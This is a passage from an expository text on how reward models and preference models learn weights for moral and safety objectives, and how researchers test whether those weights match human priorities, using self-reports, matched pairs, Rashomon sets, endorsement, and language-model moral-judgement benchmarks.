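where r_i is the predicted rating on objective i and g_i is its weight. Suppose someone asks how to pick a neighbour's lock, and only two objectives matter. Answer A gives instructions and rates 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety. Answer B suggests calling a locksmith and rates 0.4 and 0.9. If the gate recognises the risk and gives safety a weight of 0.8, B wins by 0.80 to 0.26. If it treats the prompt as a home-repair question and gives safety 0.1, A wins by 0.82 to 0.45.

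The model is additive for any one prompt, but the weight on safety can vary between prompts, as Dancy's holism would suggest. It can't vary between answers to the same prompt, because the gate takes only the prompt as input. An objective's weight can fall to zero but can't be negative, so the model can't represent the view that helpfulness makes an answer to a dangerous request worse.

Wang and colleagues found that most of the objectives correlated strongly with verbosity, so long answers would have scored highest under almost any weights. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each objective, chosen so that the adjusted objective had zero correlation with verbosity in a reference dataset. This removes length as a proxy, but it may also remove something people value. If honest answers tend to be longer because they include qualifications, the correction reduces their credit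 for honesty.

On the first version of RewardBench, the model scored 89.0 overall and 92.2 on safety, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size scored 83.6 and 87.8. Some of the gain may come from the additional ratings rather than the gate, since the two models differed in both.

Named weights make a reward model easier to inspect and correct, but they are still learned from people's choices. Wang and colleagues trained the gate on ten datasets of pairwise comparisons. If the comparisons on dangerous prompts came mostly from people who wanted the dangerous answer, the gate would learn to give safety little weight on those prompts. A developer could see the low weight and change it, but would need another source of information to decide what it should be.

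## Testing learned weights against human priorities

The simplest case for trusting a model's weights is that the model predicts well. The argument from accuracy has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model predicts people's held-out judgements.
2. Only a model with people's own weights could do so.
3. So the model's weights are people's own.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is false. Researchers can check the first premise by counting correct predictions, and in the kidney studies, several kinds of model get about 90% of choices right.

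### What accuracy does establish

Suppose someone gives two features equal weight and always chooses the patient with the higher total. If the features vary independently and have the same spread, a model that gives one feature half the weight of the other still agrees with this person on about 90% of pairs. On a graph with one feature on each axis, the two sets of weights are arrows 18° apart, so they disagree on 18/180 of the pairs. Real people also answer inconsistently, mostly on pairs with close totals. These are also the pairs on which the two sets of weights disagree, so the model with the wrong weights would lose even less accuracy.

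Accuracy is a weaker guide to whether the learned weights match human priorities when features are correlated. If the two features have a correlation of 0.95, a model that completely ignores one of them still agrees with this person on about 95% of pairs.

High accuracy does limit how far a person's weights can be from the model's. If a model that weights two independent features equally agrees with a consistent person on 90% of pairs, one of that person's weights can be at most about twice the other. Both features must also affect the person's choices in the direction the model gives them. High accuracy also shows that the listed features carry a lot of information about people's judgements, at least in cases like those in the test.

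Psychologists had to distinguish predicting judgements from explaining them long before anyone built models of moral judgement. In judgement analysis, a researcher fits a regression to one person's judgements of many cases, such as a doctor's diagnoses. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) report that hundreds of studies have found such models useful even when the models don't match the mental operations behind the judgements, a point they trace to a 1960 paper by Paul Hoffman.

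The second premise would be nearly true if people added up weighted features, the list included everything they cared about, the features varied independently, and there were plenty of answers. Accuracy on similar cases can't confirm these conditions. Researchers can learn more by asking people about their weights, changing one feature at a time, trying new kinds of cases, comparing equally accurate models, and asking people whether they endorse the result.

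### People's reports of their own weights

Researchers can ask people how much each feature mattered to them and compare the answers with the fitted weights. Agreement is good evidence that the weights match people's priorities, because otherwise the model and people's descriptions of themselves would have to be wrong in the same way. Disagreement is harder to interpret because either could be wrong. *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) describes the comparison as two attempts to recover a person's policy, one by statistics and one by self-description.

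Early research suggested that people misjudge how much weight they give to different features when making decisions. Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971), in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing in judgment*, reviewed several hundred studies. In those that compared fitted weights with people's own estimates, people tended to overestimate the weight they gave to minor features and underestimate how much they relied on a few major ones. For example, someone who chose almost entirely by life gained might report that waiting time and dependents mattered nearly as much.

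People may find it easier to recognise their weights than to state them. In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992), many people could pick out their own policy from among several people's. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* used a similar task with 32 British family doctors. They were no better at recognising the prescribing policy they had stated than the one researchers had derived statistically from their decisions. If the doctors' statements had captured something important that the statistics missed, the stated policies should have been easier to recognise.

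Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, argue that the older studies underestimated people's insight into their own choices by assuming that everyone used a weighted sum. In their experiments, each participant made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, described by nine attributes, then reported a weight for each attribute. The researchers fitted several models to each person's choices, including some in which people simplify, for example by using only one attribute. A weighted sum best described only 40% of participants. Reported weights and fitted weights usually agreed well.

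| Choices | Average correlation per person | Excluding people who used one attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Participants might have inferred their weights from memory of their choices. To check, Morris and colleagues showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them for accurate estimates of that participant's weights. These observers were less accurate than the participants, who therefore seem to have known something about their reasons that the observers couldn't infer from the choices. This makes self-reports more valuable as a test, since they aren't just another summary of the data used to fit the model. But people may be less frank about how much a patient's obesity counted against the patient than about how much they care about a kitchen, which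 few have a reason to misreport.

*Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024) reports a lower average correlation, 0.39, between the fitted weights of parents choosing schools and their importance ratings. This isn't directly comparable with the figures for homes and films, because it was calculated across parents, one attribute at a time. If every parent cared most about teaching and least about the building, and said so, they would all have ranked the attributes correctly, but the correlation could still be low if their ratings didn't show which parents cared slightly more about each one. Replacing the fitted weights with parents' own estimates would have changed 16% of their 2,828 choices.

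Keswani and colleagues made the comparison for moral choices. At the end of the fifth kidney session, participants rated how strongly each of the eight features had counted for or against a patient, from −3 to 3. They also ranked the features and could describe their strategy in words. The researchers ignored the ratings' signs, converted them into shares of a total, and measured how far these shares were from the features' shares of the Shapley values in that person's fitted model.

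Participants' ratings were furthest from the models in the two groups that had answered repeated pairs most consistently. These participants relied on few features but still rated others as relevant, which is the error that Slovic and Lichtenstein described. Less consistent participants used many features and reported many, so their ratings were closer to the models. The groups did not differ significantly in how far their rankings were from the models' rankings (p = 0.65) or in how well their written strategies matched the models (p = 0.25).

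These results are weak evidence that the most consistent people know themselves least. The difference in ratings was borderline (p = 0.05), and three independent comparisons would produce at least one result that extreme about 14% of the time by chance. The rating scale may also have exaggerated the difference. Someone who rates dependents 3 and each of the other seven features 1 gives dependents 30% of the total. If dependents have 80% of the weight in that person's fitted model, the ratings look badly wrong, even though they correctly put dependents first. Rankings avoid this problem, and they showed no difference between the groups. That doesn't mean people ranked the features accurately, because all the groups could have been equally far from their models.

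### Changing one feature at a time

A matched pair is two cases that differ in only one feature. If the weight on that feature is right, the model should predict how often people favour each case. Suppose people care about years of life gained, but a model puts the weight on youth. If a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old would both gain ten years, the model would predict a strong preference for the 30-year-old, but people would show none.

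The eight patients in the kidney study form four pairs that differ only in age, one for each combination of drinking and past cancer. The separate scores for each patient imply that people favoured the younger patient 90 to 93% of the time in all four pairs. The attribute-based model, which is additive and has a single weight on age, predicts 92%. The effect of age therefore barely depended on drinking or past cancer in this study, and the model estimated it well.

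Matched pairs control only for what the descriptions mention, so participants in that study could still have favoured the 30-year-old because they expected the transplant to add more years of life. Stating the same expected gain in both descriptions would test that explanation.

Matched pairs can also make a minor feature look important because people have nothing else to base their choice on, as with gender in the forced choices about driverless cars. A matched pair can show that a feature affects people's choices, but not how much they would give up for it.

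Trade-off pairs are better for testing the ratio between two weights. In the kidney study's fitted weights, one more drink a day counts about as much against a patient as being seven years older. Researchers could ask people to choose between a patient who is seven years older and one who had one more drink a day, and see whether they split evenly. If 80% chose the older patient, the ratio between the two weights would be wrong, at least for patients like these. An even split would support the ratio for the group, although half the participants might care only about age and the other half only about drinking.

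### Trying new kinds of cases

Testing a model on cases from a different source can reveal that it depends on a proxy. Suppose people choose patients only by how many years of life each would gain, and a model predicts their choices only from the patients' ages. The model's accuracy then depends on how closely age and years gained are correlated in the test cases. If both have bell-shaped distributions, the accuracy would be as follows.

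| Correlation between youth and life gained | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% |
| 0.50 | 67% |
| 0 | 50% |

An ordinary held-out test takes its cases from the same source as the training data, so the correlation stays at 0.95 and the model scores well. Testing it on cases from a hospital where many young patients have other serious illnesses would expose the problem.

Accuracy can fall on new cases even when the weights were right for the original ones. The new cases may be harder, and people answer hard cases less consistently. Researchers can allow for this by asking people some of the new questions twice and comparing how often the model is wrong with how often people change their answers. People may also have good reasons to weigh a feature differently in the new setting. For example, a model that fitted choices between adults perfectly might fail on choices between children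 because people think waiting time matters more for a child.

Success on new cases rules out only those proxies whose connection with the real feature is different in the new cases. If youth and life gained are just as closely connected in a second hospital, a model that relies on the wrong feature will still pass the test there.

### Comparing equally accurate models

Researchers can ask what every accurate model has to rely on, rather than what one model relies on. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, show how to calculate this. They start with a reference model and collect every model of a given type whose average error is at most a small amount ε higher than the reference model's. They call this a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter.

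They then measure how much each model in the set depends on a feature by scrambling that feature's values among the cases:

model reliance = average error with the feature scrambled / average error with the true values

A reliance of 1 means that scrambling the feature leaves the error unchanged, and a reliance of 2 means that scrambling it doubles the error. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among the models in the set.

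The lasso example shows how wide this range can be. Youth and life gained had a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and people's ratings of who deserved priority had correlations of 0.48 with youth and 0.50 with life gained. With all three measures on a common scale, four linear models have the following errors and reliance on youth.

| Weight on youth | Weight on life gained | Average squared error | Reliance on youth |
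|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.750 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.750 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.754 | 1.16 |
| 0.48 | 0 | 0.770 | 1.60 |

If ε is 0.02, all four models belong to the set, and model class reliance for youth ranges from about 1.0 to 1.6. Because one accurate model ignores youth and another uses only youth, we can't tell from the data whether people care about youth.

Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which scrambles a feature only among cases that match on the other features. Scrambling youth among patients with the same amount of life to gain raises the error of the youth-only model by less than 1%. That model depends heavily on youth, but almost all the information it uses from youth is also available from life gained.

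When the whole range is well above 1, every accurate model of that type relies on the feature. This is strong evidence that people's choices depend on the feature or on something closely connected with it, which may not have been recorded. For example, if a dataset includes age but not life gained, every accurate model might rely on age even if people cared only about life gained.

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They couldn't inspect the program, so they fitted their own models to its scores, using public criminal records from Broward County, Florida. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate model in their set depended on race and sex to the same degree as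 COMPAS.

Someone modelling moral judgement needs a similar assumption, with a person in place of the program. That assumption may fail if people decide in a way that no model of the chosen type can represent. Researchers also have to choose ε. A reasonable choice would be the amount by which a model's error varies between test splits, since a smaller difference in error is no reason to prefer one model over another. The full calculation is practical for linear models and some flexible ones but remains an open problem for neural networks. Researchers can at least compare a few accurate models of different kinds, as Cousins and colleagues did for participant P4.

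### Asking people to endorse the weights

A person may reject weights that perfectly describe their choices. Maria, the invented respondent whose choices gave each daily drink a weight of −0.6, might agree that this figure describes how she chose but say that drinking shouldn't count. Comparing the weights with her choices can't reveal that objection. If the aim is to match her considered priorities, someone has to show her the weights and ask whether she endorses them.

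Judgement analysts already show people the weights that describe their judgements, a practice they call cognitive feedback. Doherty and colleagues write that when people are learning a complex task, this is much more effective than telling them whether each answer was correct. People can evidently use their fitted weights, but improving at a task with correct answers is different from deciding whether a moral weight is acceptable.

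Asking only "Do these weights seem right?" would be a weak test, because many people would say yes out of deference to a computer's analysis or without a clear idea of what −0.6 per drink implies. A stronger test would include decoys, as in the experiments on recognising one's own policy. Maria could see her fitted weights, another participant's weights and a version of her own with drinking removed, each with the patients it would choose. She would probably learn more from the choices on which the versions differ than from the numbers. If people endorsed every version about equally, their approval of the fitted weights would be weak evidence that the weights match their priorities.

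The Moral Machine came close to testing whether people endorse the weights estimated from their choices, because visitors could use sliders to adjust an estimate of their own preferences. For social status, the most common setting was equality, which suggests that many visitors rejected a weight that correctly described their choices.

Endorsement, like any stated view, can be unreliable, because people may approve of weights that make them look fair. It also applies only to the people asked, so even if a thousand volunteers endorse a set of weights, a patient who is denied a donor kidney because of those weights can still object.

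### Language models that name and weight features

Researchers have also tested how well language models identify and weigh moral features. Many benchmarks only check whether a model's verdicts match people's. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes without understanding any mathematics. They also cite earlier work in which researchers reversed language models' verdicts by rewording cases without changing the moral content.

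Kilov and colleagues gave six language models short moral cases and asked them to name the relevant features and give each a weight, with the weights adding up to 100. The models also had to explain why the features mattered, reach a judgement and say what further information would help. Members of the public answered the same questions. About 590 other people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each part of the task. From these choices, the researchers used a Bradley-Terry model to score each language model relative to the human answers.

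The first experiment used 12 cases from published research. For the second, the researchers took 12 cases from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded words and left relevant facts among irrelevant ones. About 590 new people judged the answers, which now included some from professional philosophers. The table converts the scores into the chance that a judge would prefer the language model's answer to the human one. "Even" means the difference was not statistically significant.

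| Language model | Naming features, published cases | Naming features, new cases | Weighting features, published cases | Weighting features, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | Even | 57% | Even |
| o1 | 56% | Even | 56% | Even |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% | Even | Even |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% | 54% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Even | 45% | Even | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 | Even | Even | Even | Even |

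No language model did significantly worse than people on the published cases, and none did significantly better at naming or weighting features on the new cases. The philosophers' answers scored about the same as the public's. Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard cases make language models look more competent than they are, because their writers have already picked out what matters. The published cases may also have appeared in the models' training data.

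Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments differed in more than their cases. Different members of the public supplied the human answers, which may have been better the second time. Most of the judges lived in North America in the first experiment and in Britain in the second. GPT-4o, one of the three models that did no worse than people, had also rewritten the new cases, which could have favoured it.

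The human answers were also atypical, because the researchers collected four to six for each case and picked the best, partly for how persuasive its reasons were. They acknowledge that judges may have responded to style as well as substance. The judges agreed only modestly, with an average of 72 to 73% in the majority on each comparison. That average would have been about 64% if eight judges, the planned minimum, had chosen at random. All six language models date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

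The main limitation for learned weights is that nobody compared the language models' weights with the weights people actually use. Judges said which answer weighted its features better, and each answer had its own list of features. A language model could win by giving sensible weights that no participant's choices would reveal. The judges' verdicts are closer to endorsement than to a test of accuracy, and the judges were onlookers, not the people whose priorities are at issue. Researchers could compare the weights directly by giving people and language models the same list of features and asking both to choose between cases that trade one feature off against another.

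### Distance from the human averages

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* does make a numerical comparison with people. It covers 75 versions of language models, ranging from 270 million to one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. Most versions judged 10,000 driverless-car dilemmas, and those that reasoned at length before answering judged 5,000. For each version, the study calculates the AMCE of each of the nine Moral Machine factors and measures the distance from the human results:

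D = √(Σ (language model's AMCE − human AMCE)²)

Larger models were closer to the human averages. A model with ten times as many parameters was about 21% closer on average, so halving the distance would take about a thousand times as many parameters. Size accounted for half of the variation in distance. Extended reasoning also brought models closer, especially small ones. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size, but 95% of the models tested came out in 2024 or 2025, too short a period to reveal a gradual trend.

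The sizes of the proprietary models are estimates, and the human averages come mostly from people in Western countries. According to the study, nobody has checked whether a smaller distance means better moral judgement in practice.

A model whose average marginal component effect (AMCE) is closer to the human average may not agree with people more often. That average combines the answers of people who disagree, so it is a strange target for a model that gives one answer to each dilemma. Moral Machine visitors spared the young in about 75% of age dilemmas, which gives an AMCE of 0.49. A language model that always spared the young would have an AMCE of 1, which is 0.51 too high, while one that chose at random would have an AMCE of 0, which is 0.49 too low. The random model would be slightly closer to the human average, although its choices would match only half of the visitors' answers, compared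 with three quarters for the other model.

Different faults can also produce the same distance. Suppose the human AMCE for social status is 0.3. A language model that matches people on the other eight factors but ignores status has a distance of 0.3, and so does one that is off by 0.1 on all nine. Only the model that ignores status matches the most common slider setting.

A language model that matched the human averages exactly would also reproduce their artefacts, including those from forced choice, careless clicking and the website's mix of dilemmas. If researchers instead measured distance from the slider settings or from a survey that allowed equal treatment, some models would be closer to people and others further away, even with the same answers.
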